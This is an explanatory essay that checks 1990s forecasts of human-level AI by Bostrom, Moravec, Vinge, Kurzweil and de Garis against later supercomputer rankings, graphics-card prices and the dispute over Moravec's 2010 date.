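# How accurate were the AI forecasts of the 1990s, including those that bet on bottom-up methods?

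## What was forecast in the 1990s, and which methods were called bottom-up

In the 1990s a handful of researchers and futurists published timelines for human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning forecasts of when AI could do about what a human mind can across most fields. Several expected it to come from machines that learn, evolve or copy the brain, and had little hope for programs that rely on knowledge written by hand. The forecast dates run from 2001 to about 2040, so as of December 2026 some have passed and others are close.

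In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997 and revised the next year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described "a new-found sense of optimism and excitement" in the field. He thought it was strongest among people working on bottom-up methods: genetic algorithms, neuromorphic engineering and neural networks built directly as hardware. He added that many experts with longer experience were wary of underestimating the difficulties again. Bostrom cited no survey for either claim, so this is one philosopher's impression. The roboticist Hans Moravec, himself an optimist, did encounter the same caution. He wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and offered a few centuries as more believable.

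### AI after two disappointments

Veterans of the field remembered missed forecasts and funding cuts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Around 1973 the US defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI, and the British government ended its support at all but two universities after a critical report by James Lighthill. Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories of the field and traced many old predictions to their sources, concluded that few experts after that discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

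Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to one narrow task. Muehlhauser thinks this second boom was mostly about selling such programs and had little to do with human-level AI. Senior researchers were still uneasy, and at a panel in 1984 they introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what would follow if expectations rose too high.

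Few people made dated AI forecasts from 1971 to 1992. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser examined has only three by individuals from that period, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, both of whom extrapolated the growth of computing power. The number then rose, and Muehlhauser attributed 18 of the collection's 65 forecasts to a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Many of them were on mailing lists about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

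These forecasters were closely connected and relied largely on the same hardware trend, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them was right. Moravec's paper came out in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and Bostrom told one of the mailing lists about it in *Announcement* (1998). Bostrom had also taken his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had cited Moravec for the steady growth of hardware.

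They also agreed that the earlier failures should not count, because the computers had been too weak. Moravec argued that between 1960 and 1990, the computers AI researchers could afford stayed near one million instructions per second, roughly what he thought an insect's nervous system could do, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Since 1990, he said, the power available to AI researchers had doubled every year. Bostrom agreed that AI could not have succeeded on the earlier machines and that this obstacle was now going away.

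### Top-down and bottom-up methods

In a top-down method, people write knowledge and rules into the program. Bostrom's example was Cyc, whose team had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules of thumb by hand to give a program common sense. Moravec pointed out in *The Universal Robot* (1993) that a medical diagnosis program without common sense may prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He also reported the Cyc team's estimate that the finished database would contain over a hundred million logical sentences about everyday objects and actions.

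In a bottom-up method, abilities arise from learning, evolution or brain-like parts rather than being written by programmers. Programs that read printed text are a small example. At the end of the 1980s, according to Moravec's 1998 paper, the good ones relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers were about ten times faster, new programs could learn an unusual typeface from samples, and the best programs of 1998 learned everything they used from data.

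The bottom-up researchers in Bostrom's sentence worked with quite different tools.

A genetic algorithm is a search that imitates natural selection. The programmer writes candidate solutions as strings of numbers, called chromosomes, and starts with a population of random ones. A test gives each string a score, called its fitness. The program keeps the best strings, copies them with small random changes (mutation), splices pieces of good strings together (crossover), and scores the new generation. This cycle may repeat for a hundred generations or more. In *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), de Garis valued the method chiefly because the builder need not understand the result, which can become arbitrarily complex inside as long as its fitness keeps rising.

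A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the sum: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). The network's abilities depend on its weights, which are adjusted during training. A network can be simulated on an ordinary computer. In the hardware networks that Bostrom mentioned, the units and connections are physical circuits.

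Backpropagation is a method for adjusting a neural network's weights. The network turns an input into an output, and the program measures the error E between that output and the right answer. The program then works backwards through the network's layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change E. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers E, w → w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the step size, and repeats the process with the next example. Backpropagation was already the usual training method in 1997, but Bostrom doubted that it would work for large networks and looked for learning rules closer to the brain's.

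Neuromorphic chips have circuits that copy features of nerve cells. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and moves numbers between them in step with a clock. In a typical neuromorphic design, a unit sends nothing until enough input has built up, then sends a brief pulse, or spike. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, are stored beside the circuits that use them. These chips are hardware, and somebody still has to find a rule for setting the weights.

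### The forecasters and their dates

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected "greater than human intelligence" within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His broad definition covered a computer that "wakes up", a large network together with its users, a person closely joined to a machine, and a biologically improved human. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route than AI alone, so it is doubtful that he belongs with those who bet on bottom-up methods.

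Moravec fully belonged to the bottom-up camp, though he had his own approach. He wanted to build robots that perceive and move, and to add abilities in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them. His 1993 paper gave a timetable: robots with about the brain power of a reptile in 2000–2010, robots that learn like a small mammal by 2020, robots that simulate their surroundings before acting by 2030, and robots that reason in 2030–2040. For the last step he proposed joining the robot to a conventional reasoning program, which would come from top-down research. He had no particular faith in neural networks, which he listed with expert systems among the fads of the 1980s. The terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" were in use before these papers. In 1988 a reviewer for Kirkus Reviews described Moravec's book *Mind Children* as a case for robots designed from the bottom up, against AI researchers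 who worked from the top down.

Hugo de Garis led the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, and planned to evolve an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Bostrom put the human brain at about a hundred billion neurons. De Garis's forecast was about size and did not include human-level ability.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built a reading machine for the blind and speech-recognition software, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing capacity by 2019 and equal a thousand brains by 2029. By then, he expected, machines would claim to be conscious and people would largely believe them. The publisher of his later book *The Singularity is Nearer* traces his 2029 date for human-level intelligence to the 1999 book and its 2005 successor. Kurzweil also expected a great deal from copying the brain,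 and he predicted in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* that the means to scan an entire human brain would exist by 2020 to 2025.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Date given | Favoured method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Several routes; amplified human intelligence the easiest |
| Moravec | 1993 | Robots with most human abilities | 2030–2040 | Robots that gain abilities in the order of animal evolution |
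| de Garis | 1996 | Artificial brain of a billion neurons | 2001 | Genetic algorithms that grow neural networks |
| Bostrom | 1997 | A case for expecting superintelligence | By about 2033 | Imitation of the brain's learning rules and structure |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level intelligence | 2029 | Scanning and copying the brain |

Bostrom's forecast was about superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people at nearly everything, from creative scientific work to social skills and general wisdom. He thought it would follow soon after human-level AI because AIs would help build better AIs.

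### Four things that a forecast can get right or wrong

Bostrom's paper is the easiest of these to take apart, because he dated its components separately.

Bostrom first estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁴ operations per second (ops), a figure scaled up from the retina, and 10¹⁷ ops, which he got by counting nerve connections. He then applied Moore's law, the observation that the computing power available for a given price doubles regularly, with a doubling time of 12 or 18 months. He forecast that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that powerful.

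Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to use them in a computer. He called this "a wild guess", and he did not mean complete understanding. He thought partial understanding might be enough because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is flexible. In one experiment he cited, researchers rerouted visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles hearing, and the region became sensitive to visual features. If experience does most of the wiring, engineers need to discover only a few learning rules and a starting structure. Bostrom also said the argument would fail if every ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuitry.

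Bostrom also bet on a particular method. He proposed giving an artificial network the brain's learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a rich stream of input from cameras and microphones, then letting it learn as a child does. Even if neuroscientists had delivered everything he hoped for by 2012, somebody else could have reached human-level AI by another method.

Bostrom's arrival date for superintelligence was the first third of the 21st century. He did not show how he calculated it, but his slowest figures, 2024 for the hardware and ten more years for access to it, add up to 2034. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had outlined a case for this date without ruling out a case against it, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

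In March 1998 the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's view that computing power set the pace for AI. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec had taken his examples, such as chess and speech recognition, from fields that many AI researchers avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they believed the limit was how much a program knew, and faster machines might not help with such problems. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but held that under current circumstances computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". Vinge took an intermediate position, basing his date largely on the hardware trend but expecting that the software would probably take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive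 only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Records of supercomputers and computer prices are enough to check the forecasts of computing power. They can't settle the other forecasts, because a machine as fast as a brain may have no suitable program to run. Checking forecasts of when AI would arrive requires dated statements by individuals and a way to reach a resolution, which is a decision, by a stated rule and date, on whether a forecast came true. Vinge's forecast is hard to resolve because a network and its users might count as the superhuman intelligence he predicted.

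De Garis's project left a record of what he promised and what his group built. Comparing the two tests the method and the schedule together, and lack of money can end a project even if its idea was sound. Mathematicians and experimenters can test a method separately from any schedule, for example by studying whether genetic algorithms find good solutions to large problems or whether backpropagation works in large networks. Judging how much scientific knowledge the builders needed requires comparing the systems that eventually worked with what neuroscientists knew about the brain.

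Kurzweil made so many predictions for single years that outside judges can score each one and calculate a success rate, although the rate depends on how they read his vaguer sentences. Large collections of predictions by different people can reveal shared habits, such as a tendency to predict dates that are too early. However, Muehlhauser warned that the people who compiled the collection he studied might have found a rather different set of forecasts if they had known other people, such as machine-learning researchers.

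In forecasting tournaments, many people assign probabilities to the same questions, so researchers can test their calibration by comparing how confident they were with how often they were right. The AI tournaments took place long after the 1990s, so their results are evidence of how well cautious and bold forecasters have done more recently, but only indirect evidence about Moravec or Bostrom.

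## Forecasts of computing power, checked against the machines that were built

To predict when computers would match the brain, forecasters needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, a computer to use as a starting point, and a rate of growth in computing power. Forecasters in the 1990s predicted the rate of growth fairly well. Their estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of a thousand, and building faster machines has not shown which estimate was right.

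### Two ways to put a number on the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, went through the calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer that replaced the retina would need

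100 instructions × 1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec estimated the retina's computing power at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, the unit used at the time). He took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain.

The last multiplication is the weak step. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, objected that the retina is a flat, uniform and highly optimised tissue, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing. Sandberg also preferred to scale by the number of neurons. The retina has about 10⁸ and the brain 10¹¹ to 10¹², so the ratio is only 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded from this that Moravec's figure might be too small, but that is a mistake, because a lower ratio reduces the estimate to 10¹² to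 10¹³ ops. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on signals between small columns of cortical neurons, was higher than Moravec's, at 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one twice the size. He admitted that relying on the retina might make his estimate too high or too low.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performed about 10¹² ops. AI researchers, who then worked with machines of about 10⁶ ops, found this horribly pessimistic. His adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. For his 1988 book, Moravec scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10¹³ ops. Ten years later he scaled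 by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

At the end of the 1970s, Moravec thought that matching the brain would take 10¹² ops, and that a supercomputer could reach this in about twenty years if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories did. The fastest machine of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops, so he was right about the hardware. But by then he thought matching the brain would take a hundred times more computing power.

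He also tried to check his estimate of 10¹⁴ ops for a brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² ops, or a thirtieth of the estimate. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took this as support for the estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible if the calculation had given either figure.

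Bostrom got his higher figure by counting connections. He took 10¹¹ neurons, 5 × 10³ synapses (the connections between neurons) for each, 10² signals a second along each synapse and 5 bits of information in each signal:

10¹¹ × 5 × 10³ × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

Bostrom wrote this figure as 10¹⁷ ops, though strictly it is a number of bits per second. If a computer can process each signal in one operation, the requirement falls to 5 × 10¹⁶. He thought the true value could not be much higher than 10¹⁷ but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

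The two figures assume different kinds of program, and the lower one, 10¹⁴ ops, depended on a scientific advance as well as faster chips. That figure allows 1,000 operations a second for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The program would have to reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each cell. Bostrom pointed out that in 1997 nobody knew enough about the cortex to write such a program. He added that this shortcut would come too late to help if engineers could learn it only by first building a whole artificial brain.

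Simulating the brain in more detail takes more computing power. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom considered Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate brain tissue cell by cell, and estimated that a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops.

### Bostrom's dates, recalculated

With a starting speed and a doubling time, the date follows from one formula. If *d* is the doubling time in years, the wait is

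*d* × log₂(target ÷ 1.5 × 10¹²).

Speed would have to double 6.1 times to reach 10¹⁴ from the December 1997 machine that Bostrom cited. That would happen by early 2004 if speed doubles every 12 months, and by early 2007 if it doubles every 18. Bostrom gave a range of 2004 to 2008, so his latest date was a year later than this calculation gives.

Bostrom gave 2015 and 2024 for the higher threshold. Those years fit 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which takes 17.3 doublings, better than the 10¹⁷ in his text, which takes 16 and would be reached at the end of 2013 or the end of 2021. He seems to have calculated with the exact product and rounded it only in the text. The difference matters for the check because different machines crossed 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

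| Threshold (ops) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates | First ranked machine above it, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Early 2004 | Early 2007 | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, June 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015–2024 | Summit, June 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | Spring 2015 | End of 2023 | 2015–2024 | Fugaku, June 2020 |

### The fastest machines

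The last column comes from TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that appears every June and November. The organisers rank machines by their speed on Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a large set of linear equations. They also list each machine's theoretical peak speed, which is always higher.

IBM's Blue Gene/L, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran at 1.37 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in TOP500's *June 2005* (2005). It had also led the previous list, at half the size. By TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) its speed had doubled again to 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and no other computer had yet passed 10¹⁴. Journalists were by then using Moravec's threshold of 10¹⁴, whether or not they knew it was his. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* put the machine at nearly three times the speed of the average human brain, which matches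 the ratio of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁴. Moravec had written in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers of a decade later would be more than powerful enough, and Blue Gene/L passed his own figure about three years before then.

Bostrom's lower dates were also right, although he briefly thought they were too cautious. In August 2000 he noted that IBM planned to build a Blue Gene machine with more than 10¹⁵ ops by about 2005, and he concluded that hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected. The Blue Gene that led the ranking at the end of 2005 had less than a third of that speed.

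Summit, an IBM machine at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was the first to pass 10¹⁷ on the test, with 1.22 × 10¹⁷ in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). China's Sunway TaihuLight was the first by theoretical peak. It came online in 2016 with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁷ and a measured speed of 0.93 × 10¹⁷. Japan's Fugaku was the first to pass the unrounded threshold of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, with 4.16 × 10¹⁷ in TOP500's *June 2020* (2020). Summit, second on that list, was below the threshold even at its theoretical peak of 2.0 × 10¹⁷.

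All of these crossings fall inside the ranges Bostrom gave. From his 1997 starting point, the top speed doubled about every 14 months up to Blue Gene/L and about every 15 months up to Fugaku. But the range for the higher threshold was nine years wide, so it was not hard to hit. Bostrom also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, so the later dates lie past the point where he trusted his method.

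Some of the growth came from building bigger machines. According to the TOP500 tables, Blue Gene/L drew 716 kilowatts in June 2005 and Fugaku drew 28,335 kilowatts in June 2020, about forty times as much. Speed per kilowatt doubled only about every 29 months between those dates. Bostrom argued in 2000 that the measure that matters is how much computing a fixed sum, such as 100 million dollars, buys. That can't be calculated from the speeds and kilowatts in the TOP500 tables.

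The fastest machines have since improved more slowly. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 list with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second (TOP500, 2026). It was already first in June, so the record took six years after Fugaku to grow about fivefold, doubling every 30 months. If Bostrom's 12-month doubling had held until now, the fastest machine would be about 350 times faster than LineShine. With 18-month doubling, the fastest machine would be less than half as fast as LineShine. Over the whole period, the 18-month rate was much more accurate. LineShine would still need to be nine times faster to run the cell-by-cell simulation that Bostrom described in 2005.

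### How the precision of the arithmetic changes the dates

Linpack counts operations on 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about sixteen decimal digits. Neural networks usually work well with much shorter numbers, which the same chip can process faster. AnandTech listed Fugaku's peak as 0.54 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with 64-bit numbers, 1.07 × 10¹⁸ with 32 bits, 2.15 × 10¹⁸ with 16 bits and 4.30 × 10¹⁸ with 8 bits.

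A newer test called HPL-AI, later renamed HPL-MxP, allows lower-precision numbers for most of the calculation. Summit scored 5.5 × 10¹⁷ on it, compared with 1.5 × 10¹⁷ on Linpack, according to FOSSlife's *Japan’s Fugaku System Tops Latest Supercomputer List*. TOP500 lists Summit with the same number of nodes and the same chips in 2018 and 2020, so by this measure, hardware that could reach 2.5 × 10¹⁷ probably existed two years before Fugaku. The American machine El Capitan has reached 16.7 × 10¹⁸ on the test, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*. That is about nine times its Linpack speed.

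Low-precision numbers are arguably closer to what Bostrom had in mind, since he allowed only 5 bits for each signal in the brain. The choice of precision determines the answer for cheap hardware but hardly matters for supercomputers, because a factor of four or eight shifts the date when they reach his estimate by a few years within a wide range.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec thought that nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any human can do, so he cared more about when a "brain" would cost about $1,000 than about record-setting machines. In his 1998 paper he expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second (10⁸ MIPS) before 2030, and in 2004 he still gave about 2030 for a $1,000 machine. He could have assumed faster growth. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, about 20 doublings short of 10⁸ MIPS. Doubling every 12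 months, the rate he saw in the late 1990s, would have closed that gap by 2017, and doubling every 18 months would have closed it by 2027.

Graphics cards are the fairest hardware for this test, because they give the most arithmetic for the money and people run neural networks on them. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, and the smaller RTX 5080 for $999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. The speeds below are for the RTX 5090 and come from *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. The last column divides them by the card's launch price.

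| Length of the numbers | Whole card (operations per second) | Per $1,000 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.6 × 10¹² | 0.8 × 10¹² |
| 32 bits | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16 bits, with totals kept in 32 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8 bits | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 bits | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 bits, skipping zeros | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The fastest row is about two thousand times the slowest. With the 64-bit numbers that TOP500 uses, $1,000 in 2025 bought less than a hundredth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain. With 32-bit numbers it bought half, and with 16-bit numbers it bought all of it, five years earlier than he forecast. Adjusting for inflation brings the 32-bit result closer to his forecast. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so the card's $1,999 price was worth about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The middle column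 is therefore the right one to use, and its 32-bit figure is 10¹⁴, almost exactly his target. The card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

Peak figures overstate a graphics card's general computing power, however. A card reaches them only when thousands of small circuits are all doing the same kind of calculation, and Moravec meant a general-purpose computer that could run any program. In his replies to Hanson, he described trying in 1992 to fit a robot's mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. Graphics cards suit neural networks, which consist mostly of large, regular multiplications, but might not have suited Moravec's robot programs.

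By late October 2026, the price of the RTX 5080 had doubled since its launch, to $2,000 (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). Graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). If the RTX 5090 has also doubled in price, $1,000 now buys 0.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and no longer buys the machine Moravec forecast except at 8 bits or fewer. The deadline for his forecast is about three years away.

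Speeds have also risen less than advertised. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* found the RTX 5090 to be 27% faster than its predecessor, the RTX 4090, with both 32-bit and 8-bit numbers. Much of the larger gain that Nvidia advertised came from adding support for 4-bit numbers.

Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by 2019 was wrong by his own measure. He estimated the brain's computing power, also by counting connections, at about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Even the most favorable row of the table, for a card sold more than five years after his deadline, falls short by a factor of twelve, or six after correcting for inflation. Moravec used nearly the same trend but came close, mostly because his figure for the brain was lower and his deadline was later.

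### Whose computers, and what they lacked

Moravec, like Bostrom, expected AI researchers to wait for machines with the computing power of a brain. He thought they would get them only once computing became cheap. When a commentator suggested spending twenty million dollars on a supercomputer for AI, Moravec replied that it would really cost hundreds of millions and that too few people saw a need for it. But he allowed that Microsoft or another company might one day decide to give its researchers far more computing power.

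That is roughly what happened, on a scale neither of them planned for. Only 27 new machines entered the TOP500 list in November 2026, the fewest ever, because AI data centres are taking so much of the new hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power installed for AI equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The total would match the computing power of 150 million human brains by Moravec's estimate and 60,000 by Bostrom's unrounded one, though neither number is a good guide to what the machines can do.

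In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom wrote that Blue Gene/L had already passed Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ ops, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Reaching that speed did not by itself produce AI. This does not refute Moravec, since nobody tried to build a mind on Blue Gene/L, but it does not confirm that 10¹⁴ ops is enough either. As long as computing power keeps growing, computers will eventually pass any threshold, including a wrong one, and a thousandfold error in the threshold shifts the date by only ten to fifteen years.

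In his exchange with Moravec, Hanson also asked whose computing power was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, then firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest should speed up progress, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

Moravec answered with a small model. It assumes that a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and that their computers cost the same. Each computer starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and full AI needs 10⁸ MIPS. These researchers have adequate hardware in year 20. If the money instead goes to ten researchers with a $10 million computer each, they have adequate hardware in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model left out how many trials were needed and how that number depended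 on the size of the workforce. He noted that if adding people caused no losses, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Moravec conceded a good deal here. If ten researchers with a computer as powerful as the brain would fail because they could run too few trials, then computing power determines how fast AI advances only while enough people are experimenting with it.

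Hanson also objected that some problems called for knowledge and not speed. Moravec replied that McCarthy and other founders of the field had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. The unconscious part, he said, needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether collecting those terabytes would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec never answered directly and appealed instead to evolution, which had produced intelligence with no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, sided with Hanson. He recalled that the Fifth Generation project had promoted its machines by how many logical inferences they made per second, and that not much had come of it.

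Hanson was right that knowledge was a separate obstacle from computing power. But the researchers he described expected that people would have to enter it by hand, as the Cyc team was doing. The language models of the 2020s acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge by training on text, which takes enormous amounts of computing. Faster machines did help with the knowledge problem, once there was a method for turning computing power and a large stock of text into knowledge. Nobody could have predicted from chip speeds when that method would appear.

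In 1998, Moravec expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to process large sets of training examples and copy the results into every machine sold. But his 10¹⁴ ops is an estimate of what it takes to run a mind that has already learned, as is Bostrom's 10¹⁷. Neither of them worked out a separate date for when there would be enough computing power for training. The biological anchors report of 2020 later tried to estimate how much computing training would need.

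## Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive

Moravec and Bostrom could calculate from a trend when computers would be fast enough for human-level AI, but they had to rely on judgement to predict when someone would build it, as did Vinge and Kurzweil. Most of the four forecasters' deadlines fall between 2028 and 2040, so it is too early to assess them. Three earlier deadlines have passed, and people still dispute whether Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010.

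### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) gave two deadlines for greater-than-human intelligence, 2023 and 2030. Vinge first wrote that people would create it within the next thirty years. He then noted the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" has no fixed end date if people keep repeating it, so Vinge also named specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

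He gave no probability for this and described how the forecast might fail. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, in which case those computers might be too slow by a factor of 10¹⁰. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or about fifty years if speed doubles every 18 months.

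Vinge thought that in this last case superhuman intelligence might never arrive. Engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further hardware progress, and performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. That warning sign did not appear on schedule, since the top supercomputer speed kept doubling about every 15 months until 2020.

Vinge (2010) kept the same range of years in *The Technological Singularity*, presented at a conference on applied AI five years into that range. He called the Singularity, his name for the upheaval that superhuman intelligence would bring, the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. He thus allowed that a war or some other disaster could prevent it.

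His target had become stricter, though. In 1993 he had required only intelligence greater than human, without specifying at what, but in 2010 he described creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", which is much harder to achieve. He also listed a world full of networked sensors and processors that together become intelligent as a separate route, which he had only touched on in 1993.

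### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

In December 2021 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary conversation with several forecasters. In it, Moravec presents his 1988 book and predicts strong AI, an older term for human-level AI, "in 2010 or thereabouts" (Yudkowsky, 2021). Moravec is the first example of someone who dates AI by comparing computers with living things, a method Yudkowsky calls "The Trick That Never Works" in his subtitle. If Moravec really gave that date, he was wrong.

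Several readers replied that he had not. One thought Yudkowsky had misread a sentence about hardware. Another pointed out that the book put human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. A third skimmed the book again and thought the forty-year forecast referred only to the computing power of a personal computer, and that the book predicted machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

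In the book, Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine needed 10¹³ ops. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. This was a forecast about the price of computing power, and its first half came true early. Moravec noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ ops.

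In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that machines would reach human equivalence within forty years. Elsewhere in the book, he described a robot that would work alongside people "in half a century", or about 2038. He expected its reasoning to be "astonishingly better than a human's" and its perception and movement to be roughly as good as ours.

Yudkowsky's reading has some basis, because Moravec believed that computing power set the pace for AI. A reader might therefore conclude that a supercomputer as powerful as a brain would soon become intelligent. Even the critic who accused Yudkowsky of misreading the sentence about hardware thought the book implied that AI would have transformative effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins.

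But Moravec recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s, when he decided to write the book, he thought it unlikely that even one supercomputer would be used for AI, so he worked out when a much cheaper machine would be powerful enough. He also recalled that the book put 10¹³ ops in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, which is consistent with the book's sentence about hardware. If the price falls from $10 million to $1,000 over twenty years, it halves 13.3 times, or once every 18 months, and reaches $10,000 in about 2025.

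The 2010 date was therefore a forecast of hardware, and Yudkowsky was wrong to present it as a date for human-level AI. Moravec's actual dates for that, 2028 and about 2038, are still ahead, so they can't yet be counted as failures or successes of his method.

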